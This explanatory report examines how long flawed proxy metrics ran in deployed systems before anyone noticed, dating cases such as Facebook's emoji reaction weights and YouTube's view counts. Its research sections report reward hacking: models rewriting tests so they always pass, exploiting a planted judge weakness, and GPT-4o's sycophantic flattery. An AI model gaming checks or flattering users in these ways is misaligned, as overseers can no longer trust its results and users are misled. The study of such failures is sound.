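# Detection lag in deployed algorithms: how long a flawed proxy ran before anyone noticed, and who noticed

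## What a proxy–objective gap is and why it can stay hidden after release

Organisations that run automated systems on large numbers of people usually rely on a measurable proxy for something they can't measure. For example, a hospital may want to give a limited number of places in a programme of extra nursing and appointments to its sickest patients. It has no single measure of how sick a person is, but it does have insurance claims, so it uses software to rank patients by how much they are expected to cost next year. This mostly works, since sick people tend to cost more, but a sick person who struggles to get to a doctor costs little and ranks low. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a system of this kind and found that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but that Black patients were considerably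 sicker than White patients with the same score. Someone who audited only the cost predictions would have missed this difference.

The *proxy* is the number that engineers train a system to maximise or match, that staff tune it towards, or that an organisation uses to decide cases. The *true objective* is the outcome the proxy stands for, here the need for care. A *proxy–objective gap* exists when the proxy looks good but the true objective is worse than the proxy suggests. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and can change the proxy. The *detection lag* is the time from the day the proxy starts to guide decisions for real users to the day someone able to check the gap first sees it in data.

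People usually have good reasons for using a proxy. Spotify's *What is a Proxy Metric?* gives the common ones: the real outcome may show up only long after a decision is due, vary so much by chance that an experiment would miss a change in it, or have no direct measure at all. Proxies also tend to track their objectives when they are chosen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy as a quantity that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations that arise under some ordinary way of behaving, the "base policy". For example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. The paper defines *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy and ending up with less of the true reward than the base policy delivered. This can happen because optimisation moves a system away from the ordinary behaviour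 under which the correlation held.

A proxy–objective gap is broader than reward hacking because a proxy can fail without anyone optimizing hard for it. Predicted cost, for example, misranks patients from the first day it is used.

### Three ways a proxy exerts pressure

Training is the most direct way for such a gap to arise. Engineers turn the proxy into a *reward signal*, a score used in training to make some of a model's outputs more likely than others. OpenAI did this when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its chatbot to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o. This kind of training is a search for high-scoring outputs, and it can find some that aren't good. A new training run can also create a gap that the previous version of the model didn't have.

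Pressure can also come from people. A product team tries out changes and keeps the ones that raise the proxy, usually based on an *A/B test*, which gives two random groups of users different versions and compares them. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, describes how this goes wrong at a music service. Spotify cares about retention, meaning whether listeners are still there months later. Likes are a reasonable early sign of retention, because a listener who likes a song probably intends to come back to it, until a team enlarges the like button and adds an animation. Schultzberg reports having seen real experiments in which the proxy rose by 20% but the long-term metric, once the data came in, had barely moved. He gives no dates or sample sizes, so this is testimony from an informed insider that others can't check.

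Or the proxy may simply decide. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, every patient whose score lay above the 97th percentile was automatically up for enrolment. A fixed decision rule like this involves no search. Unless the patients or the doctors change, the gap on the thousandth day is about the size it was on the first. (The same software also involved training, since its makers had fitted it to match cost. Real systems often combine the forms of pressure.)

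Fixed rules, products tuned by a team, and trained models all belong in a record of detection lags, because in each a measurable proxy influences what happens to people and somebody has to notice when it diverges from the objective. But a two-year lag means something different in each, so ranking the cases by length alone would conflate them. Under a fixed rule, the evidence of the gap was there from the start, and nobody with the right data looked for two years. Where a team has been tuning a product, there may have been little to find for the first eighteen months. With a trained model, the count arguably restarts at each new version, and a short lag may be due as much to a sudden, obvious change as to a vigilant operator.

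### Why a testbed exposes the gap

Researchers who study reward hacking write down the true reward themselves, an advantage that operators lack. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that score well. For each task they specified a proxy to train the agent and a true reward that only they consulted.

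In one task, set on a highway on-ramp, the objective is a short average commute and the proxy is high average speed. Small models learned to merge their cars into the traffic, slowing the other drivers a little. Larger models learned to stop on the ramp and stay there, so the cars on the main road, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, never had to brake. Average speed went up, but so did average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Across nine pairs of proxy and objective, Pan and colleagues saw the true reward fall in five, and in four of those the fall was abrupt as models grew. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so showing such a correlation may not be enough to clear a proxy for use.

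A toy example shows how little the proxy alone can reveal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written cleaning robots in a simulated room. One carries dirt to the bin, and the other hides whatever dirt it is standing on. Over 20 random layouts, the robot that hid dirt averaged a proxy score of 24.0 and the one that used the bin averaged 23.9, although their true scores were 0.0 and 3.6 respectively.

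Researchers who record both the proxy and the objective can date when a model starts to exploit its reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on scores from a second model acting as judge. They deliberately planted a weakness in the judge, which added half a point whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. They logged the score with and without this bonus, and defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which the difference between the scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both passed a threshold. The onset came as early as step 68 for one weakness and as late as step 478 for another, and in two of the eight set-ups the model never exploited the weakness. The date also depends on the thresholds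 chosen, and in one run the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 under different reasonable thresholds.

The gap is clear in a testbed partly because researchers stipulate what counts as the true objective. Wang and colleagues' "clean" score still comes from a language model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to an exact standard by using arithmetic puzzles, where the proxy is whether a test file reports success and the true reward is whether the sum comes out right. One of the models in the study ended up cheating on over 96% of problems, typically by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers could count this because sums are easy to check. They point out that in the large systems companies train for real work, the true reward is expensive to evaluate, requires judgment, and sits behind private infrastructure.

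### The same gap on a dashboard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the typical shape of the trouble. They trained proxy reward models to imitate a larger "gold" reward model, which played the part of human judgment because real human labels cost too much. Then they optimised language-model outputs against the proxies, in one method by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed

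R(d) = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the selected outputs have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises, peaks at d = α/2β, and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. The proxy score meanwhile keeps climbing. Better proxies help, though with diminishing returns: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a later study of the same effect, varied the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward grew roughly with the logarithm of that number, or slightly more slowly.

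Suppose a music app tunes its product towards likes, and each month of tuning moves it one unit along the curve, with α = 6 and β = 1. The proxy gains 6 points a month. After *m* months, listener satisfaction has changed by m(6 − m) points on the same scale.

| Month | Proxy (likes), change since start | True objective (satisfaction), change since start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +5 |
| 2 | +12 | +8 |
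| 3 | +18 | +9 |
| 4 | +24 | +8 |
| 5 | +30 | +5 |
| 6 | +36 | 0 |
| 7 | +42 | −7 |
| 8 | +48 | −16 |

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates points that matter for real cases. Months two and four are equally good for listeners, even though the proxy doubles between them. An operator that surveyed its listeners only once, at the end of month three, would find them happier than ever and might not bother with a second survey. The gap also has no single starting date. The proxy already overstates the benefit in month one, satisfaction starts to fall in month four, and it takes until month seven for listeners to be worse off than if the team had done nothing.

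After deployment, the true objective mostly goes unmeasured. Pan and colleagues note that in applications such as traffic control the true reward may be visible "only sporadically or not at all". Companies do try to measure it. But in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023), Richardson, Zito and colleagues, working mainly at Google, explain that the long-term metric a company cares about is a poor guide in a single experiment, because it is too insensitive to separate real effects from noise and its short-term movement can differ from its long-term one.

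An A/B test is only as reliable as the metric it compares. Kohavi (2012) recounts that a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results, yet queries per user rose by over 10%. According to glinden (2012), a blogger who had worked at Amazon, revenue per user also rose by over 30%, as people clicked on advertisements instead of the search results. Because the cause was a bug, nobody had to judge the change by those two metrics, but both would have counted in its favour if someone had made it on purpose. The same blogger recalls that pop-up advertisements at Amazon won their A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were making customers less happy and, in the longer run, reducing revenue.

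OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update shows the same pattern. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. But the model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. The A/B tests were a weak check on this because people can like a model that flatters them.

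The people in charge also have little reason to look for a gap. Schultzberg observes that companies often judge teams on quarterly metrics, and that a team may be working on something else by the time the long-term data arrive. He describes a longer check, in which Spotify leaves a tenth of users on the old version for several weeks, but even this measures retention at only around six weeks, which is still short of the long term.

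In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested whether simple detectors could spot the gap from a system's behaviour, without seeing the true objective. The detectors compared a suspect agent's actions with those of an agent that humans already trusted. Each detector scored under 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. These were baselines meant as a starting point, but they had a trusted agent to compare with, which the operator of a new recommender or chatbot may not have.

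Operators who plan to fix misspecified rewards after release need to know how soon they or others will find the faults, who will find them, and what happens to users in the meantime. Answering these questions takes dated cases that show, as far as documents allow, when a system came into use, when someone first warned of a fault, and when the fault was confirmed, publicly disclosed and corrected. The cases here come from four groups of systems. Recommender systems choose posts, videos and songs using clicks, watch time and other signs of engagement as proxies for value to the user. Healthcare algorithms use cost, billing codes or short-term survival as proxies for medical need. Scoring systems used by schools and public agencies infer merit or fault from past grades, averaged income or earlier investigations. Chatbots and AI agents learn from users' approval and from rewards for style, rather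 than from a direct measure of whether an answer was good.

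## How to date a detection lag

Measuring a detection lag means choosing a start date and an end date, and both take some judgement. In January 2018, Facebook launched a ranking system that gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. The lag was about 22 months if it ended when the company's researchers linked some reactions to misinformation, about 32 months if it ended when Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, and about 45 months if it ended when the public could read about the problem. An employee raised the issue before launch, so the lag is negative if it ends with the first warning. Each of these end dates is reasonable, but comparing the lags of two systems is a mistake if they were measured to different kinds of event.

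Before looking for dates, it helps to write down the proxy and its true objective as narrowly as possible. A large ranking change bundles many proxies, and evidence against one of them can easily end up in the file of another. The dates then go in this order:

1. Fix the *start of use*, the date from which the proxy influenced what real users got. Take the general release, and note any earlier trial on a sample of users.
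2. Find the *first warning*, the earliest dated record of someone naming the gap, whether or not they could prove it.
3. Find the *confirmation*, the date on which data first showed the gap to someone able to check it.
4. Find the *public disclosure*, the date on which people outside the operator could first read about the gap.
5. Find the *correction*, the date on which the operator changed, reweighted or withdrew the proxy.

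Events don't have to happen in this order. Facebook made its correction a year before the public heard of the problem.

Each date needs a source and a note of its precision, since a lag calculated from "late 2017" is less exact than one calculated from "11 January". Each also needs the name, or at least the job title, of whoever gave the warning, did the analysis or published it. The *detector* is the person or group that first recognised the gap, which may not be the one that proved it or made it public.

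Dates are often vague, so the lag is often a range. The shortest possible lag runs from the latest possible start to the earliest possible end, and the longest runs from the earliest possible start to the latest possible end. Suppose a system went live in "spring 2015", meaning March to May, and a study found the fault in "2017". The lag could be anywhere from 19 to 34 months, and writing "about two years" would hide this uncertainty. When two reports contradict each other, it is better to prefer the one based on a dated document and keep the other as the outer end of the range. Averaging them makes no sense, because at least one is wrong.

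### What counts as noticing

A worry voiced before launch counts as a first warning and gives a negative lag, but it can't be a confirmation, because it is a prediction about a system nobody has used yet. Staff at a large company presumably make many such predictions, and the ones that prove wrong seldom reach the public, since neither leakers nor reporters have much reason to pass them on. An early warning that proved right is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the fault was foreseeable. Still, once somebody has described what might go wrong, the operator knows what to measure from the first day. The time from such a warning to the confirmation shows how long a specific question went unanswered.

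A complaint without data can also be a first warning, as long as it has a date and names the gap. "Posts that make people angry have been getting more reach since the change" is specific enough, even if its writer has no figures or has something to gain, but "My feed has been awful lately" is too vague. If only people with data counted, the operator's analysts would nearly always appear to notice first, because patients, students and ordinary users rarely see the operator's data. But treating complaints as confirmation would make almost every lag very short, since someone dislikes nearly every change to a popular product.

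Operators also tend to reduce a proxy's influence before they remove it. The record should then list every stage, and the correction is the stage that removed the fault identified in the confirming evidence. Using the first small cut would understate the lag, while using the last adjustment would overstate it, because most operators keep making changes.

### Facebook's emoji reactions

In February 2016 Facebook added five reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. They became more important when, as part of an overhaul of the News Feed, the company adopted a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which awarded points for the ways people respond to a post. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on internal documents, lists the weights for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction 5, a reply to an event invitation 15 and a "significant"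 comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were to each other. The proxy here is the extra weight on reactions, and the true objective is interaction that users find meaningful.

Facebook had done some research on the weights, in a little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post as a result. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research non-profit, told Metz that the internal note didn't mention asking users about the posts themselves. This seems like the weak point, because people may enjoy getting reactions even if the posts that attract the most reactions aren't worth anyone else's time.

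Sources disagree about when the weights came into use. Metz cites a note of 21 December 2017 that sets out the weights for deployment early the next year, and dates the public introduction of MSI to 11 January 2018. The Washington Post's report of 26 October 2021, which drew wide attention to the emoji weights, dates the fivefold weight to 2017. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* dates the reactions themselves to 2017, which is a year too late. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of the Post's report, dates the fivefold weight to the launch of the reactions, and adds that Facebook said publicly then that they would count "a little more" than likes.

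Some extra weight may well have existed before the new system. Facebook also tested MSI on samples of users three times before launch, which might explain a 2017 date. January 2018 is still the best choice, because a dated internal note supports it and employees were discussing the fivefold weight as a plan in late 2017. If Facebook had been using that weight since some point in 2017, the lag to confirmation could be as long as 35 months instead of 22.

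The first warning came in that discussion, when an employee asked on an internal message board whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the News Feed with more controversial than agreeable content. The employee's example was that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while one about a political figure punching another would get angry reactions and perhaps five times the distribution. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces the question in its summary of the Post's report, published the same day as the report. Colleagues replied that it was possible, but that the company knew of the risk and was working to avoid promoting "engagement bait". The employee had more or less described how to test for the problem, by comparing how much controversial and agreeable content people saw before and after the change.

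In April 2019, 15 months after launch, another employee wrote that he and his colleagues were collecting evidence that political figures were exploiting angry reactions. They admitted that they didn't have much yet, so this counts as a second warning. Confirmation came in November 2019, when a study by Facebook's researchers found that angry, haha and wow reactions were more frequent on low-quality civic news, toxic civic posts, and civic and health misinformation than on other civic and health content. The lag from 11 January 2018 is between 21.7 and 22.6 months, depending on the day in November.

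How much did the study confirm? It found a correlation between certain reactions and content that researchers had classed as bad. It didn't measure what users thought of that content. An internal report of July 2020, 30 months after launch, came closer: the more haha reactions a civic post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Nor did the 2019 study show that the weight was causing people to see more bad content. The best evidence on that came after Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to Nieman Lab's summary, the company's data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, with no loss of activity. (Facebook changed several other weights in the same overhaul, so some of the improvement may have come from those.)

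A stricter standard would therefore put the confirmation in mid or late 2020. November 2019 is still the right entry, because from then on someone inside the company had figures showing that the proxy gave extra points for reactions typical of bad posts. The summer of 2018 is too early. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Facebook's surveys that summer found many users who thought their feeds had got worse, but the surveys were about the feed as a whole and couldn't show whether reactions, comments or reshares were to blame.

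### A correction in stages

Reports agree on where the weight of the angry reaction started and ended, but not on the path between.

| Date | Angry | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| During 2018 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | probably 1.5 |
| September to October 2020 | 0 | love 2, the rest between 1 and 2 |

The disagreement over 2018 affects the lag. Techdirt and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* both report that Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to four times that of a like that year. Techdirt adds that the other reactions stayed at five, and that the company had realised anger was a problem. If so, somebody at Facebook may have had evidence of the problem in 2018, and the lag would shrink to less than a year. But Metz cites an internal note of 11 December 2019, when all reactions still carried the same weight,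 and another internal report from that month gives the angry reaction four times the weight of a like. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is to infer that Facebook cut every reaction to four in 2018. That would fit both December documents, and it would mean the cut was not specifically about anger.

By January 2020 Facebook had decided to lower the weight of all reactions again while keeping them equal. The Hill gives the new weight as one and a half likes and quotes a staff member's explanation that "the voice of caution won out", meaning caution about ranking one emotion above another. Metz reports that a proposal dated 31 July 2020 set the weight of the angry reaction at zero, after staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". An internal post on 15 September announced that the change would take effect around 1 October.

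That makes the lag to correction about 32 months, or closer to 33 counting to the planned switch. The earlier cuts were partial corrections because they reduced the weight of all reactions but still counted an angry face as much as a heart. Internal documents list weights of 2 for love and "care", which Facebook had added that April, and 1 for haha, wow and sad. Techdirt instead lists 2 for sad and 1.5 for haha and wow, but these differences don't affect the dates.

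Facebook tried other remedies along the way. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin (2022), in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list an internal test of reducing the effect of angry reactions on ranking. By 2019, according to Techdirt, the company could also demote posts that drew a disproportionate amount of anger. Demotion may not have achieved much. Nieman Lab explains that Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. A measure like this belongs in the notes to a record because it didn't change the proxy itself.

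### How the public found out

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook until May 2021 and had been on its civic integrity team. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the number of internal documents she shared at more than 1,300. The documents went first to the Wall Street Journal, for a series that began in September 2021, and then, according to Nieman Lab, to the television programme *60 Minutes*, Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a consortium of news organisations.

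Public disclosure has two possible dates. In September, Hagey and Horwitz reported in the Journal that a reaction was worth five points and that staff had warned the overhaul was making Facebook angrier. In October, the Post added the employee's question from before launch and the 2019 finding about angry reactions. Readers could therefore learn of the weight after 44 months but of this particular gap only after 45, so the later date is the one to record.

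According to Nieman Lab, a 2019 report by people outside Facebook had already found that the angry reaction dominated many pages after the change. But they didn't know the weights and couldn't compare reactions with Facebook's internal measures of quality, so their finding was only a warning. Some of the documents have been public since 2 May 2022, when Gizmodo published 37 on ranking, with redactions. It held back two parts of a series on MSI because they contained sensitive information.

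In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker describes a "posting culture" inside the company that makes leaked documents easy to misread. An employee's post on a message board may be one person's passing thought, so it's worth recording what kind of document each date comes from. Here the date of the first warning comes from a question in a discussion, the confirmation from a study, and the correction from an announcement to staff.

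### The objection about "love"

Critics of the Post's report had a fair point. Its headline set "five points for anger" against one for a like. Techdirt complained that many readers would think Facebook had singled anger out, when love, haha, wow and sad had carried the same weight. Wolfe (2021), in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, adds that people clicked love 11 billion times a week and angry 429 million times, or about 26 to 1. Most of the extra points must have gone to posts about things like marriage engagements and births. Nothing in the record, then, supports the idea that Facebook set out to promote anger.

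But a feed ranks individual posts, so the totals across the platform can mislead. Facebook (2021) explains that its models predict how likely a user is to take each kind of action on a post, and that it weighs the predictions by what people say in surveys is meaningful. Leaving out every other input, imagine three posts under the weights of early 2018:

| Post | Expected responses | Points |
|---|---|---|
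| A cup of coffee | 100 likes | 100 |
| A political insult | 40 angry reactions | 200 |
| A new baby | 50 love reactions | 250 |

The insult post scores twice as high as the coffee post, although fewer than half as many people respond to it and all of them are angry. The baby post scores higher still. The mix of reactions also varies by subject. In the July 2020 report, haha was the most common reaction on civic posts, so the 26 to 1 ratio is a poor guide to the content where researchers found problems.

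The objection changes the description of the gap but not the dates. Facebook's mistake was to give every reaction the same bonus, whatever the person meant by it. Love reactions were common, which may help explain the lag, because anyone who checked whether reactions in general were a good sign would mostly have been measuring love.

The record for this case has five lines, and later cases follow the same form.

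| Event | Date | Months from start | Who | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | January 2018 (some reports have 2017) | 0 | Facebook | Metz, from an internal note |
| First warning | Late 2017, month uncertain | Below 0 | An employee, name redacted | Internal message board; Nieman Lab |
| Confirmation | November 2019 | About 22 | Facebook's researchers | Internal study; Nieman Lab for the year |
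| Public disclosure | 26 October 2021 (the weight alone, September 2021) | About 45 (44) | Haugen, through journalists | Nieman Lab; Hagey and Horwitz |
| Correction | Announced 15 September 2020 for about 1 October | About 32 | Facebook | Metz, from an internal post |

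## Recommender systems: engagement as a stand-in for value to the user

The emoji weights were one part of Facebook's 2018 overhaul, and the ranking as a whole has a separate timeline. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) all used engagement (the clicks, comments, shares and viewing time they could count) as a proxy for how much people value what they see. Engagement is an unusual proxy because it's also close to what these companies sell. They make most of their money from advertising (ProMarket, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media*, 2025), so they need people to stay and look at adverts. Some gaps between engagement and value therefore cost the operator money while others bring money in, which affects how long they last.

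### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

When Mark Zuckerberg announced the new ranking in January 2018, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. He cited research suggesting that interacting with other people is better for well-being than passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz found another reason in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. The proxy was therefore meant to serve both well-being and the business from the beginning, and a rise in comments could help the business without improving well-being.

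The point system gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a significant comment. A component called "downstream MSI" also raised a post's score if the algorithm predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Suppose Ana's cousin posts a holiday photo, and a page she follows posts an article attacking a politician. Facebook predicts three points from Ana for the photo, which she won't reshare. It predicts only two points from her for the article, plus a one in ten chance that she will reshare it and start an argument among her friends worth 40 points. The article scores 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6, twice as much as the photo. (The numbers are invented, and the real system had many more inputs.) Ana sees the article first because of how other people are expected to respond to it, even though she is more interested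 in the photo.

By the summer of 2018, engagement on Facebook and value to its users were already diverging. Tests that August showed that the fall in comments had slowed and that the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. But the company's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

These surveys asked about the whole feed, so they were too general to date the problem with emoji reactions but are suitable for judging the ranking overall. They date the confirmation to between five and eight months after launch. That confirmation is fairly weak, because people often dislike a redesign and Hagey and Horwitz don't mention a comparison group that kept the old feed. They also report a memo that found some benefits, since users thought posts shared by close connections were more meaningful than those from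 distant acquaintances. By a stricter standard of evidence, the confirmation came in April 2019, about 15 months after launch.

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018. His company had published a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its news videos and articles on self-care had trouble getting any attention. Peretti wrote that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had something to gain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But he precisely described the gap between what the ranking rewarded and what it was meant to reward, and Facebook's data scientists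 took up his complaint in a memo. Republican officials had also complained that June, but about conservatives losing reach.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told them about the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigns. But if these accounts are even roughly right, the gap between engagement and value to users widened after launch because the people writing posts adapted to the proxy, so a survey in the first month would have missed it.

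The same month, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing it for posts on civic and health topics helped curb false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020, 26 to 29 months after launch.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the proxy in question, however. If bad content was raising MSI, any effective fix would lower it, and Facebook would count the drop against the fix.

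The public could have learned about part of this before Hagey and Horwitz published their report in September 2021. On 26 May 2020, about 28 months after launch, *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) quoted a slide from a 2018 presentation warning that Facebook's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". The article dealt with engagement in general and didn't describe the point system or downstream MSI, so September 2021 is still the date for this gap.

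Facebook responded to the 2021 report by saying that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions". The spokesperson, quoted in FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that engaging with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. Both points may be true, but neither addresses the internal finding that the ranking rewarded posts users thought were poor.

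### The experiments during the 2020 election

The best public evidence on how Facebook's ranking affected people's politics comes from experiments that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran with 17 academics. Meta could not restrict the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users given a feed with the newest posts first with users who kept the normal ranking, covering about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), by the same team, reports an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds.

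Both changes had large effects on what people saw and did. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Users without reshares saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, because reshared content comes more often from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones.

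Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, which is roughly how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In a commentary on the results, Cunningham (2023) puts the effects at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. The experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, but the researchers measured attitudes after about six weeks on average.

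This weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking was quickly making individual users more hostile to the other party. It provides little evidence about slower effects or about effects on people who write posts, such as the Polish campaigners. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect. He still doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation in the United States, partly because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed.

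By late September 2020, Facebook had already reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts and was about to set the weight of angry reactions to zero. The researchers therefore compared their alternative feeds with a ranking that Facebook had partly corrected. Polarisation was also not part of the objective Zuckerberg had announced. The experiments do not establish whether people found their feeds more valuable, which the 2018 surveys had covered.

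### Court testimony and the Facebook record

Testimony in 2026 trials adds to the account of Facebook's motives. Zuckerberg said in a deposition shown to New Mexico jurors that the company had treated time spent as a major goal until some point in 2017 and had focused on other metrics since (WSOC-TV, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*). This fits a start in January 2018. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified as an expert in the same state, argued that Meta misled users by using the term "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement (Hughes, 2026, *For Meta, 'meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*). The press has described only a small part of the exhibits in these cases, so an earlier internal finding could still turn up, but nothing reported so far changes any of the dates.

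| Event | Date | Months from start | Who | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | January 2018 | 0 | Facebook | Hagey and Horwitz |
| First warning | Late 2017, about reactions only | Below 0 | An employee | Internal message board |
| Confirmation | Summer 2018 (stronger evidence, April 2019) | 5 to 8 (about 15) | Facebook's data scientists | Hagey and Horwitz, from internal documents |
| Public disclosure | September 2021 | About 44 | Haugen, through journalists | Hagey and Horwitz |
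| Correction | Spring 2020, for civic and health posts only | 26 to 29 | Facebook | Hagey and Horwitz |

The data scientists who ran the surveys were the ones who noticed the problem. They noticed it quickly for the ranking as a whole, and most of the delay came afterwards.

### YouTube's views and watch time

Until 2012 YouTube recommended videos largely by how many views they got. A view is a reasonable sign of interest, but it comes at the start of a video, when the viewer has seen only the title and thumbnail. Uploaders could therefore get their videos recommended more by promising something the videos didn't contain. If someone clicked on "You won't believe what this shark does", saw no shark and left after a few seconds, YouTube still counted the view as a success.

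YouTube could find this gap itself by comparing clicks with how long people stayed, since it already had both sets of data. Suppose it shows two videos to 1,000 people each. The one with a misleading title gets 200 clicks and viewers stay for 15 seconds on average, while the one with an accurate title gets 80 clicks and an average of five minutes.

| | Views | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 200 | 50 minutes |
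| Honest title | 80 | 400 minutes |

The misleading video gets more than twice as many views as the honest one, but the honest one gets eight times as much watch time. In 2012 YouTube made watch time its main proxy for value to the user, which removed most of the reward for misleading videos.

YouTube opened in 2005 and must have recognised that the old proxy was failing by the time it made the switch, so the detection lag was under eight years. It was probably much shorter, since uploaders needed time to learn which titles worked and YouTube needed a recommendation system for them to exploit. A more exact figure would be a guess without a dated internal document.

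In 2013 YouTube made the new proxy a company-wide target, setting a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*).

Watch time is also an imperfect proxy. If one video explains how to fix a dripping tap in two minutes and another takes 12, the longer one earns up to six times as much credit for solving the same problem. Watch time also doesn't distinguish an evening that someone enjoyed from one that they regretted. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers how satisfied they were with what they had watched. Surveys come closer to measuring value to the user, but few people answer them, so they can only supplement watch time, which is available for every viewer.

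Lawyers and YouTube still dispute how far engagement differs from value to the user. In February 2026 Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, testified in Los Angeles in a case about whether social media companies had deliberately made their products addictive. The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* reports that he told the jury YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value. The plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents in which engagement was a priority, and others that referred to outside research on the harm of watching too much. Goodrow agreed that children shouldn't lose sleep over YouTube and said the company had added timers and reminders to take breaks for this reason. Neither side was neutral, and the lawyer pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price. The press report doesn't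 date the documents about harm, so it's unclear from them when YouTube's staff first knew of it.

| Event | Views as the proxy | Watch time as the proxy | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 2005 at the earliest | 2012 | YouTube |
| First warning | Not established | Not established | |
| Confirmation | By 2012 | Not established | YouTube, for views |
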